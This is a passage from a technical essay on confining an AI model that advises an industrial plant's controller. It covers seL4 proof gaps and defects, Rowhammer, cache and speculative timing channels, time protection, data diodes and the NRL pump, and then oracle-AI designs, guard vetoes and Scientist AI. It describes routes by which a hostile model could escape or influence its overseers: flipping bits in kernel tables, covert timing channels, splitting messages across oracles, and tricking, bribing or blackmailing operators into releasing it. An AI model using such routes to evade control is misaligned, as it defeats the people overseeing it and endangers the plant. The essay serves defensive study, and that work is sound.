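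Whether seL4 is verified also depends on the board it runs on. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) listed five RISC-V platforms that run seL4, only one of which had been a verified platform the year before. The talk was part of a DARPA-funded effort to extend the proofs to many more platforms.

#### Mixed-criticality systems

On 29 June 2026, Proofcraft announced the first functional correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality configuration, on RISC-V. This configuration is for computers that run vital and less important programs together. A program may run only if it holds a capability for processor time, which gives it a budget of *C* microseconds in every period of *T* microseconds, so its share of the processor is at most *C*/*T*. In Heiser's example, a network driver gets 2 microseconds in every 10. It can interrupt a control loop whenever a packet arrives, but it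 can't take more than 20% of the processor.

This is more flexible for the plant than turns of fixed length. The owner could give the controller a high priority, so that it responds at once to a pressure alarm, and cap the AI model's budget so that it can't starve other programs of processor time. But as of 2026, nobody has proved integrity or confidentiality for this configuration, so an owner who wants the isolation theorems has to use fixed turns.

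Fixed turns have at least become easier to use. The confidentiality proof previously required a single schedule, which developers compiled into the kernel and could never change. Proofcraft reported on 1 June 2026 that it had implemented and verified a way to load different fixed schedules while the system runs. The plant could use long turns while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones during operation, when the controller needs to respond quickly.

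Neither arrangement guarantees that the controller meets its deadlines unless the owner also knows the longest time the kernel can spend on a single operation. Researchers calculated a sound limit for this in 2011, but the calculation became unusable around 2017 because the analysis tool had no maintainers and nobody had reliable figures for how long the processor's instructions took. *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports a new analysis for the mixed-criticality kernel on RISC-V. The first complete run gave about 21 million processor cycles, or 21 milliseconds at one billion cycles per second. It used placeholder instruction timings, so the result shows only the order of magnitude.

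#### More than one core

The seL4 proofs still cover only a kernel running on a single processor core. seL4 also has a version in which several cores share one kernel, but it is unverified. Proofcraft is instead extending the proofs to a static multikernel, which lets applications use several cores by running a separate copy of seL4 on each. This work was unfinished in late 2026. Until it is complete, the proofs don't cover a system whose owner moves the AI model to its own core to keep it from interfering with the controller.

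### Where the defects were

The seL4 project has found no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects in that code since the integrity proofs. Defects in unverified code are easier to assess from individual releases. The table includes examples from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), and from version 16.0.0.

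| Version and date | Flaw | Systems affected | Why the proofs didn't exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Kernel crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | Multicore Arm with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Kernel crash from faulty records of virtual processors | x86 with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A virtual machine and its manager could together run their own code with the kernel's privileges | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | Unverified configuration |
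| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Kernel crash during cache maintenance | 32-bit Arm without virtual machine support, including verified configurations | The proofs assume that cache management is correct |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One virtual machine could overwrite a register value belonging to another | Arm with virtual machine support, including verified configurations | The proofs assume that switching between programs is correct |

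The last two flaws matter most to an owner who has chosen a verified configuration. Every version before 16.0.0 contained the cache flaw, even on the type of system with the most complete set of proofs. The kernel didn't check whether a page was still in use before starting hardware maintenance on it. In the formal model, cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, so the model could not represent the resulting fault.

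"No defects in verified code" is therefore a narrower claim than the one the owner needs, which is "no defects in verified configurations". However, triggering the cache flaw required capabilities that Microkit doesn't give to its components, so an AI model running as a Microkit component couldn't have crashed the kernel this way. If the owner had instead given the model free memory to manage, the model could have created those capabilities itself.

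Murray and colleagues warned in 2013 that a kernel might fail to handle a register missing from its formal model, and the register flaw is an example. The kernel failed to save and restore a register that operating systems use when translating memory addresses. With the right timing, one virtual machine could change the value another was about to read. The Foundation rated the flaw medium severity because it affected only that register, and only software running at the privilege level of a guest operating system. An AI model running as an ordinary program under seL4 couldn't have used it, but one with control of its own virtual machine might have.

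Proof work also finds flaws before a configuration counts as verified. The Foundation says the mixed-criticality proofs uncovered a number of the problems that version 16.0.0 fixed. That release also worked around a version of the widely used GCC compiler that, on RISC-V, incorrectly translated the system call a program uses to give up the processor.

Later in 2026 the developers released seL4 17.0.0. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they concentrated on unverified configurations and on the parts of verified configurations that the formal proofs don't cover. Those parts include the assembly code, the boot code, and the code that manages caches and address translation, according to the project's list of assumptions. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several issues. It described some of the changes as relevant to security and recommended that everyone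 upgrade. The accompanying Microkit release also contained security fixes.

In a verified configuration, the proofs leave an auditor a few thousand lines to examine, compared with tens of millions for Linux. The auditor also has to check that the hardware matches its formal model. The flaws in version 16.0.0 show that this work is necessary even after many years of use.

### Rowhammer

No software audit can remove the assumption that the memory chips work correctly. A typical memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. Accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change the bits there. Murray and van Oorschot used this hardware fault, called Rowhammer, as their example of a gap between a machine and its formal model. It can let a program alter memory that it has no right to write, even though the program accesses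 only its own memory.

The integrity theorem does not protect the plant against this. If the controller's pressure limit is in a memory row next to the model's data, the model could change the limit without making any access that the kernel would refuse.

A changed bit in the kernel's own data could do more damage. The kernel keeps its capability tables in the same memory chips, along with the tables that determine which pages each program may use. Changing an entry in either kind of table could give the model a right that the policy doesn't allow. The integrity theorem requires the policy to bound the system's authority, so the theorem would no longer apply to any later step. Heiser writes that when hardware misbehaves in this way, "all bets are off", for seL4 as for any other operating system.

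Hardware can reduce the risk. Error-correcting memory repairs some changed bits and detects others, and refreshing the cells more often gives a disturbance less time to build up. Neither measure guarantees that no change gets through.

Physically separating the programs' memory is a firmer remedy. If the rows close to the model's memory contain nothing that belongs to anyone else, the model can disturb only data that it may change anyway, and the reasoning behind the integrity theorem applies again. seL4's design helps because the initial program decides where all free memory goes. But the kernel keeps its records about the model in memory taken from the model's own share, so the layout must also keep those records away from the model's data. The engineer also needs to know which addresses are physically close together on the chip, which manufacturers often don't publish. An engineer who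 can't find out can run the model on a separate computer with its own memory chips.

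## 2018 to 2026: Timing channels and one-way links

Moving the AI model to a separate computer would also address timing, which the 2013 seL4 theorems do not cover. When the model and the controller take turns on one processor, the model can change how fast the controller runs without altering the controller's memory.

### How a cache carries influence

A processor works much faster than main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. When a cache is full, loading new data pushes old data out. If the AI model works through a large table during its turn, it pushes out the controller's data, and the controller starts its next turn more slowly than if the model had been idle.

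Other parts of the processor behave similarly. The branch predictor predicts which path a program will take, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent address translations. Engineers call such features the microarchitecture. They affect how quickly a program runs but not its results, so the manufacturer's definition of the processor's instructions omits them. Kernel proofs start from that definition, so they omit them too.

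The delays are short. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, emptied all the caches when they were full of a program's data. Refilling them took the program about 0.25 milliseconds on an Intel processor and 0.77 milliseconds on an Arm board. A hostile model could probably cause a delay of about that length whenever it hands over the processor. A controller that adjusts a valve ten times a second might tolerate such delays, in which case the system would satisfy Rushby's safe protection but not strict protection.

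Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack that used the same effect to steal a secret key. One program watched the cache activity of another program, running on a different core, as that program decrypted a file. The pattern of activity revealed the key, although the decryption program was working normally and the two programs had no permitted means of communication.

### What Spectre and Meltdown changed

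In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit speculative execution. To avoid waiting for a slow result, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards their results, but the data they loaded stays in the cache, where timing can reveal it.

Meltdown let speculative instructions on affected processors use kernel memory before the processor enforced the rule against reading it. With Spectre, the processor speculatively runs a correct program's instructions in cases the programmer had ruled out, such as reading past the end of a list even though the program checks the list's length first. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, writes that nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable.

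Meltdown and Spectre both defeated isolation that was correct in software. Meltdown violated the assumption, made in every kernel proof, that the hardware enforces memory permissions. Spectre is a harder problem for people who write proofs, because a vulnerable processor still computes the results its manual specifies. A theorem about those results can be sound, and its stated assumptions true, while secrets leak through timing.

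Spectre also showed that an attacker can make non-malicious code act as the sender in a covert channel. Security engineers had traditionally worried less about covert channels than about other leaks, because they thought a covert channel needed a program on the inside that sends deliberately.

The danger in both attacks is that the plant's AI model could read an access token that the controller accepts. Neither attack lets the model write to the controller's memory, since the processor discards speculative writes, and reading seL4's capability table would not give the model any new authority.

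### Partition, flush and pad

Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should control programs' effects on one another's speed, just as it controls access to memory. They called this time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4. It treats the system as a set of domains, such as the controller's and the model's, and has three main parts:

- **Partition:** the kernel gives each domain its own part of the larger caches.
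- **Flush:** when the processor passes from one domain to another, the kernel resets the smaller caches, the TLB and the branch predictor, which it can't divide.
- **Pad:** the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next domain.

Partitioning relies on a technique called page colouring. In the larger caches, the physical address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go. Pages of memory that compete for the same part of the cache have the same colour, and the kernel gives each domain pages of different colours. If the cache holds *S* bytes, each page holds *P* bytes, and *w* pieces of data can share each position in the cache, the number of colours is

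*S* / (*w* × *P*).

The Arm board has a one-megabyte cache with *w* = 16 and four-kilobyte pages, so the cache has 16 colours. The plant's owner could give eight to the controller and eight to the model.

Padding is necessary because flushing takes a variable amount of time. The processor must write changed data back to main memory, so a model that has changed a lot of data makes the switch slower and could delay the controller's turn. Waiting until a fixed time hides the difference if the wait is at least as long as the slowest possible switch. The wait must also cover the longest system call that the model could start just before its turn ends. Sillitoe and colleagues' calculation of the kernel's longest operation still used placeholder instruction timings, so an owner can't yet use it to prove that the padding is long enough.

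The kernel is also shared between domains. When Ge and colleagues separated only the domains' own memory, one domain could still signal to another through the traces that system calls left in the cache. The Intel machine leaked 395 bits per second this way, nearly four times the Orange Book's threshold for a high-bandwidth channel. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak to almost nothing. Each domain also receives device interrupts only during its own turns, so the model can't set a timer to interrupt the controller.

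#### Measured leakage

To measure leakage, Ge and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the sender's action *X* and the time *Y* that the receiver measured:

*M* = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)

H(*X*) is the receiver's uncertainty about the action, in bits, and H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after the measurement. If timing reveals nothing, *M* is zero. Estimates from samples are rarely exactly zero even then, so the researchers shuffled the data to destroy any real connection and calculated *M*₀, the largest estimate that chance would plausibly produce. They counted *M* > *M*₀ as evidence of a leak.

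Here are some of the results, in thousandths of a bit per action:

| Source of the leak | Processor | Unprotected | With time protection | *M*₀ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 data cache | Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TLB | Intel | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Level-2 cache | Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Level-2 cache | Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Duration of the flush | Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

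The Intel level-2 cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, which loads data a program is likely to need. Turning off the data prefetcher cut the leak to 6.4, still above that test's threshold of 4.1. Intel offered no instruction to reset the hidden state completely, so no kernel could close the channel with the prefetcher on.

#### Costs

Time protection added little overhead on these machines. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds, which is 0.3% of a turn if domains take turns of 10 milliseconds. Switching took less than two microseconds without protection and several hundred if the kernel flushed every cache. Having only half the cache slowed most of the benchmark programs by less than 2%, although one slowed by 6.5% on Arm. When that program shared the processor with a hostile program, it ran 2% faster with full protection than without it, because the hostile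 program could no longer displace its data. A controller might benefit in the same way. Messages between programs became about 14% slower on Arm and barely changed on Intel.

Time protection doesn't work if the model and the controller run at the same time on different cores. They share a connection to main memory, so the model can slow the controller by taking up bandwidth. Ge and colleagues thought this channel was probably impossible to close on the hardware of the time, so they assumed that only one domain runs at a time. An owner who moves the model to its own core to keep it from interfering with the controller therefore gives up time protection.

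### Turning a question about time into one about memory

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that measurements can never prove that a leak does not exist. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray argued that a proof was possible for hardware that gives the kernel enough control. If every shared part of the processor is either partitioned or reset, a prover can reason about which program could have affected each part without calculating how long anything takes.

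Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, turned this idea into a formal model. Their main difficulty was that the exact order in which a processor accesses memory depends on details that manufacturers don't publish. They therefore replaced the order with a set, the touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might access while it serves a domain. The set may be too large, as long as it satisfies one condition:

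touched addresses ⊆ addresses in the running domain's partition.

The proof then covers every sequence of reads, writes and flushes that stays within the set. It assumes only that the sequence the hardware performs does not depend on anything hidden from the running domain. Programmers can therefore reorder the kernel's memory accesses without invalidating the proof, which helps to extend it from the specification to the C code.

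In the plant, the argument follows the processor from the model's turn to the controller's:

1. During its turn, the model may do anything to the small caches and to its own part of the large cache. It may also affect when the switch begins.
2. By the condition on touched addresses, neither the model nor the kernel working for it disturbs the controller's part of the large cache.
3. The flush puts the small caches into a fixed state, and the padding ends at a fixed time.
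4. The controller therefore starts at the same time, with the caches in the same state, whatever the model did.

Buckley and colleagues checked a general version of this argument in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that a kernel prevents leaks through the microarchitecture if it meets the condition on touched addresses, satisfies a slightly stronger form of seL4's confidentiality property and switches domains correctly. Nobody had yet proved that seL4 meets those requirements.

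The theorem also requires a processor that can reset all the state inside a core, divide its larger caches and wait until a fixed time. According to Sison, the Intel and Arm machines that Ge tested had no instruction for resetting many parts of this state and no hardware support for waiting until a fixed time. Researchers at ETH Zürich, working with the seL4 group, added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor that resets the core and then waits. The instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing the level-1 data cache.

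Formalising the design exposed a mistake in it. Ge's kernel loaded its remaining shared data into the cache during each switch to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that this works only if one knows the cache's exact rule for discarding data. They concluded that the shared data could shrink to a record of which domain runs next, which the kernel always reads in the same order.

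#### The proof in September 2026

In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the proof for seL4 was still unfinished. The team had connected the kernel's abstract specification to the conditional theorem, except for the condition on touched addresses, whose proof was in progress. For the C code, Liang had demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel, mainly the code that looks up a capability.

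The team originally planned to have the specification add each address to the set as the kernel accessed it. But reading memory then changed the state of the specification, and many existing proofs relied on reads leaving the state unchanged. The plan altered the specification in more than 125 places. After the team had made some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs about the specification, and nobody knew how many more would appear in the proofs about the C code.

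The new plan uses a fixed set of addresses for each domain. The team has to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside the set, and then show that this makes checks on the C code's memory accesses succeed. Because the set is fixed, reading memory doesn't change the specification's state, which removes the main cause of the breakages.

The hardware needs a separate proof. PlanV, a Munich company, will verify the implementation of `fence.t`, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*.

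Even the finished theorem would not cover the plant, because it applies only to domains that never communicate, and the controller has to send its log to the model.

### Why a read-only monitor is not automatically silent

In the seL4 version of the plant, the controller writes to a log page that the model can only read. The integrity theorem guarantees that the model can't change the page, but the model's reads can change how long the controller's next access to the page takes.

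Sison explains that the cause is the cache. When a program reads shared memory, the processor brings the data into the cache and may push other data out. This can speed up or slow down later accesses by the program that writes to that memory. Page colouring doesn't help, because a shared page has only one colour. If the page has the controller's colour, the model's reads disturb the controller's part of the cache. If it has the model's colour, the controller's log entries sit in the model's part, where anything the model does may displace them.

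Read-only access stops an AI monitor from changing data but not from affecting timing, so it can't establish the controller claim, even though people often treat it as proof that a monitor can't affect what it monitors. The delay is small, since each displaced piece of data requires one extra trip to main memory. Many plant owners could allow for the delay in the controller's schedule, but an owner who wants strict protection has to remove it.

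Notifications have a similar problem. If the controller notifies the model of a new log entry, the kernel may have to write to the model's memory, and the time this takes depends on the state of the model's cache. Buckley and colleagues point out that making every notification take the same amount of time would not be enough. The kernel accesses different addresses depending on whether the model is ready, which leaves different traces in the small caches that the controller uses next.

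#### Comparing the remedies

In *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, Sethu (2025) built and tested several ways of sharing memory on Cheshire, the RISC-V platform that has `fence.t`. The percentages in the table are increases in the time it takes to switch domains, not in a program's total running time. Switching takes up only a small part of each turn.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
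| Share a buffer in one domain's colour and reload it at each switch | Clear leak | Time to reload the buffer |
| Share a buffer in a colour of its own and reload it at each switch | Weak leak, visible on first use | Also takes a colour from the domains |
| Give each domain its own buffer and have the kernel copy between them | No leak found | About 34% per page |
| The same, with a trusted program doing the copying | No leak found | 26% for one page, about 19% per page for 20 |

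Reloading fails because Cheshire's large cache discards data at random. Suppose the kernel reloads two pieces of data that belong in the same group of eight places. Both fit if the group was empty, but if another program had filled it, the second has a one in eight chance of pushing out the first. The other program's activity therefore affects which data is in the cache after the reload. Sethu expects the same failure on any processor that discards data at random and can't flush selected parts of its cache.

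Copying avoids the problem because the two programs no longer share any memory. The controller writes to its own buffer. When its turn ends, the kernel or a trusted program copies the contents to the model's buffer, always taking the same amount of time. Nothing the model then does to its copy changes the controller's part of the cache.

Copying large buffers slows the switch. With 20 pages, or 80 kilobytes, the switch took 7.8 times as long as usual when the kernel did the copying and 4.8 times as long when a trusted program did it. A controller that logs a few readings per turn would need only one page. Copying also fills the model's part of the cache with log data, and Sethu did not measure how much this slows a realistic workload.

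Sethu also redesigned notifications so that the kernel delivers them only when it switches domains, which prevents the sender from telling whether the receiver was waiting. The tests detected no information flowing back to the sender. With the relevant data already in the cache, sending took 1,347 processor cycles, compared with 1,211 for an ordinary notification.

These measurements come from one platform, and one result remains unexplained. Sethu found a channel that appeared to run through the scheduler's data, which the kernel was supposed to keep separate for each domain. Loading that data in advance hid the channel well enough to complete the tests, but Sethu calls the workaround fragile and says the channel may have a different cause.

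Better hardware could make copying unnecessary. Cheshire's large cache also supports partitions of different sizes that can be flushed individually, so the kernel could reset only the part that holds the shared page. In September 2026 the team was adapting seL4 to use this feature and adding the padding that the flush requires. It had not yet verified any of these communication methods.

### Data diodes

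Two computers with separate processors and memory have no shared cache, but a network cable between them normally carries data in both directions. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving computer has no light source, so it cannot send a signal back through the link, even if its software is faulty or attacked.

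If the plant's owner puts a data diode between the controller and the model's computer, the controller can send its log, but the model's computer can't send anything back. This is much easier to check than a kernel proof, because an inspector can look at the hardware. The model's advice then needs its own route to the operator, such as a screen that has no connection to the controller.

The drawback is that the sender never learns whether its data arrived. Ordinary network protocols wait for acknowledgements and resend lost data. Across a diode, the sender has to transmit at a rate the receiver can handle and repeat enough of the data that the receiver can recover from some losses. If the model's computer stops working, the controller carries on as before, as the owner wants, but somebody on the other side has to notice the gap in the log.

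### The NRL Pump

In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) proposed a compromise in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. They wanted a computer at a lower security level (Low) to send messages reliably to one at a higher level (High). Reliable delivery requires High to acknowledge each message, but High could leak secrets to Low by varying how long it takes to do so.

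The pump is a trusted device between the two. It stores each message from Low, forwards it to High, and sends Low an acknowledgement of its own. It delays that acknowledgement by a random time whose average matches High's recent response times. Low therefore slows down when High falls behind, so the pump's memory doesn't overflow, but the delay doesn't reveal how long High took to respond to any particular message. This greatly reduces the timing channel's capacity but doesn't eliminate the channel.

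In the plant, the controller would be Low and the model High. The pump would suit an owner worried about the model secretly sending out information. It is less suitable for protecting the controller, because it deliberately passes the model's average speed back to the controller. If the controller waits for acknowledgements, a model that slows down will slow the controller too. To prevent this, the owner would need either a diode or a separate logging program that waits in the controller's place.

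### Nuclear guidance on links to safety equipment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 staff guidance, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues*, covers how computers that shut down a reactor may communicate with less critical ones. It treats communication as a threat to timing as well as to data. A safety processor should not depend on anything outside its own safety division to do its job. It should not exchange acknowledgements with outside equipment or accept its interrupts. A separate communications processor handles the link, and the two processors exchange data only through memory set aside for that purpose.

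The guidance permits shared memory, even though this may give the reader a back-channel, but it limits the consequences. The safety processor has priority when both processors need the memory, and designers must allow for the longest possible access when calculating the safety processor's cycle time. This is Rushby's safe protection, in which outside activity may cause some delay but never enough to prevent the safety function. For most plants, it is probably a more realistic goal than identical timing.

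The rule for incoming messages is stricter. A safety channel should not receive outside communication unless it supports or enhances the safety function. An AI model's suggestions for saving fuel would not qualify, however good they were. The controller in the plant could follow the same rule by sending its log out and accepting nothing from the model's computer.

### Signals across an air gap

Computers separated by an air gap, meaning they have no network connection, can still affect each other physically. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University measured several such channels from computers already running hostile software. Heat carried up to 8 bits per hour between machines 40 centimetres apart in *BitWhisper* (2015), and fan noise carried up to 900 bits per hour over several metres in *Fansmitter* (2016). Changes in power consumption carried up to 1,000 bits per second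 to a device attached to the building's power line in *PowerHammer* (2018). The remedies are distance, shielding, quieter cooling and filters on the power supply. These channels threaten secrets more than they threaten the plant's controller, which has no need to detect signals such as fan noise. Heat is the most likely exception, because many processors slow down when they get hot, so the model's computer should not share a cabinet with the controller.

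## 2012 to 2026: When the advice itself is the path

Suppose the plant's owner runs the AI model on its own computer in a separate cabinet. The model receives the controller's log through a data diode, and its only output is a risk score on a screen that no other program can read. The model can still move the valve through the operator, who will probably cut the flow after seeing a score of 95. No isolation mechanism can remove the score, because it is what Lampson called a legitimate channel, an output that the program has to produce.

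### Oracle AI

Researchers met the same problem when they asked how people could safely use an AI more intelligent than themselves. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke explain why perfect confinement doesn't solve the problem. An oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail the people who read its answers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead someone to release it. They mention informal games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another to let it out. The oracle players won surprisingly often, although games between volunteers are weak evidence of how operators in a control room would behave.

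A completely sealed model would be useless because nobody could observe it. But what an observer learns from the model may change what they do. The owner can at least limit the information the model receives about its readers. A model that receives only pressures and flow rates has little information it could use to manipulate an operator, unless the log also records how operators responded to its earlier scores.

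An isolation proof is therefore meant to show that the declared channel is the only one, not to prove the valve claim. If the model can affect the valve only through the score, the owner can record each score, restrict its format and study how operators respond to it. If the old scheduling program also reads the scores and sends its own commands, even a perfect study of the operators will miss part of the model's influence.

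### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for an untrusted oracle. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then give such an answer, whatever the question.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Suppose the operators want a forecast of tomorrow's peak pressure, *F*:

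1. The oracle gives its forecast, *o*.
2. A random device decides, with some small probability, to erase the forecast.
3. If the device doesn't erase it, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do the operators see the forecast.
4. If the device does erase it, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic checker waits for the actual peak and rewards the oracle according to how close the forecast was.

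Write *I* = 1 if the device erases the forecast and *I* = 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule whose average is highest when the forecast equals the average of *F*. A common choice is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². Its average is

−(variance of *F*) − (average of *F* − *o*)².

The oracle can't change the first term, because nobody reads an erased forecast. It can reduce the second term to zero by forecasting the average of *F*. An answer that would persuade a reader to release the oracle earns no reward, because the oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

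The forecast therefore describes what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose a surge will take the pressure to 12 bar unless someone intervenes, and operators who read a forecast of 12 will open a relief valve and keep the peak to 9. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score badly for forecasting 12, because the pressure would then peak at 9. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 12, which is what the operators need to know.

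Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if no forecast was published.

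The design prevents an oracle from earning reward for a forecast that comes true only because it was published. In the same example, if *x* is the profit without a forecast, a published forecast *p* comes true when *p* = 0.7*x* + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 1.75*x*. That company would have made 6 without a forecast, but an oracle rewarded on published forecasts could announce 10.5 and be exactly right.

The design has several conditions:

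- The question must concern something the checker can measure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer is erased.
- The oracle must have no way to manipulate the checker.
- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. The first could anticipate this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people read the second one's answer.

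If the device erases 1% of forecasts, plant operators miss about one correct warning in a hundred, so the owner needs another safeguard against the surge.

The design also relies on isolation, because an erased forecast must have no other route to a reader. Unlike the seL4 theorems, it assumes that the oracle maximises the reward its designers specified, within a single question. Training may produce a network with different aims, for which the scoring rule gives no guarantee.

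### The low-bandwidth oracle

In the second design, the oracle must choose its answer from a list of outputs that the designers are confident can't lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

An oracle can still send a long message through restricted answers if it gives many of them. A score from 0 to 100 carries under seven bits, but a model that posts one every minute sends about 9,600 bits a day, enough for roughly 200 words of plain text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to depend only on the current answer, so that the oracle earns no extra reward by spreading a message over several.

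Using several oracles brings the problem back. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. The combined message may be dangerous even though each half is safe. If release would reward both oracles, both gain by contributing to such a message. Splitting a question is safe only if someone can check the first answer and settle its reward before asking for the second.

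Operators always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling. If asked which company's shares will rise most, the oracle may raise a company's share price just by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it.

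The plant's owner needs more from the list than these designers did. "Open the valve" can't release anything from its box, so it would qualify for *L*, but it could be disastrous advice when the pressure downstream is high. The list would protect the plant only if every item were harmless in every state the plant can reach. An interlock on the valve is a more practical safeguard.

### An adviser with a veto

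Many designs use an AI model as a guard. Another system, such as an AI agent that operates an industrial plant, proposes an action, and the guard estimates the risk. Software runs the action only if the estimate is below a threshold. People may describe the guard as advisory because it only produces a number, but the software acts on that number without human review.

The guard fails the controller claim because changing only its estimate changes the signals to the valve, even when the sensor readings, the operator's commands and the agent's proposals stay the same. The guard also has authority over the valve, as Miller and Shapiro use the word, although it may lack permission to send the controller anything.

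It may seem that a program which can only say no has little power. That depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the agent has three proposals and moves to the next whenever the guard blocks one:

| Agent's proposals, in order | Guard blocks | Action that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the flow, hold, open fully | Nothing | Cut the flow |
| Cut the flow, hold, open fully | Cut the flow | Hold |
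| Cut the flow, hold, open fully | Cut the flow, hold | Open fully |

Here the guard determines the action, although it proposes nothing. Even if the agent gets only one attempt, a refusal can do damage. For example, blocking an order to cut the flow during a pressure surge is as dangerous as opening the valve at the wrong time.

An engineer can still prove something useful about this arrangement. Put a small gate program in front of the controller and give it the only reference through which the agent's actions can reach the controller. If the gate's code is correct, then

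actions that run ⊆ actions that the agent proposed,

so the guard can't originate an action. The owner then has to ensure that doing nothing is safe, or exempt emergency actions from the veto.

#### The case for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building the guard as a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals to pursue through its estimates. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

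The world model weights each theory by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data:

weight of theory ∝ 2^(−length of theory in bits) × P(data | theory).

To assess an action, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(harm | action) = sum of weight × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose two theories fit the plant's data equally well and have equal weight. One gives a 10% chance that opening the valve quickly will burst a pipe, and the other gives no chance. The average is 5%, so a guard with a 1% threshold blocks the action. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies entirely on the second theory and outputs a risk of zero.

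Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control to an AI requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals, all together. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can act only by reporting probabilities, and its training rewards accuracy on fixed data rather than any outcome in the world. They also argue that every consistent question has one correct probability, given the data and the choice of prior. A system that reports this probability cannot choose an answer for its effect on readers.

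They accept that an accurate oracle still influences the world, and that several different predictions might each come true if announced. One remedy, which resembles the counterfactual oracle, is to ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This works only if the assumption is consistent with the system's information. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the assumed event has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, which leaves the system with the freedom that the design was meant to remove.

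Similarly, a guard should be asked "If this action ran, would it cause harm?" rather than "Will this action cause harm?" The answer to the second question depends on the guard's own estimate, because a high estimate stops the action and so prevents the harm.

The design's weak point is that a real network only approximates the single correct probability that perfect training would produce. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the network's error and using a stricter threshold where the error may be large. This helps when the system has roughly the right theories, but if training never finds the theory in which the pipe bursts, the average omits it. They acknowledge that no feasible search is guaranteed to find every good theory. When they published the plan, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields.

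A related paper develops the mathematics of the veto. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive inequalities of the form

true probability of harm ≤ a bound that the guard can estimate.

The guard rejects an action if the bound is too high, and developers don't have to define harm completely in advance. The bounds assume enough computing power to approximate the weights on the theories. This kind of guarantee addresses the valve claim, which isolation proofs can't, but it depends on the network computing good estimates, whereas the integrity theorem holds whatever the network computes.

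Even a Scientist AI that worked as intended could become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal and has other software carry out the answers. The model would be the same program as before, so a verifier could detect the difference only by mapping what reads its output.

### What readers do with advice

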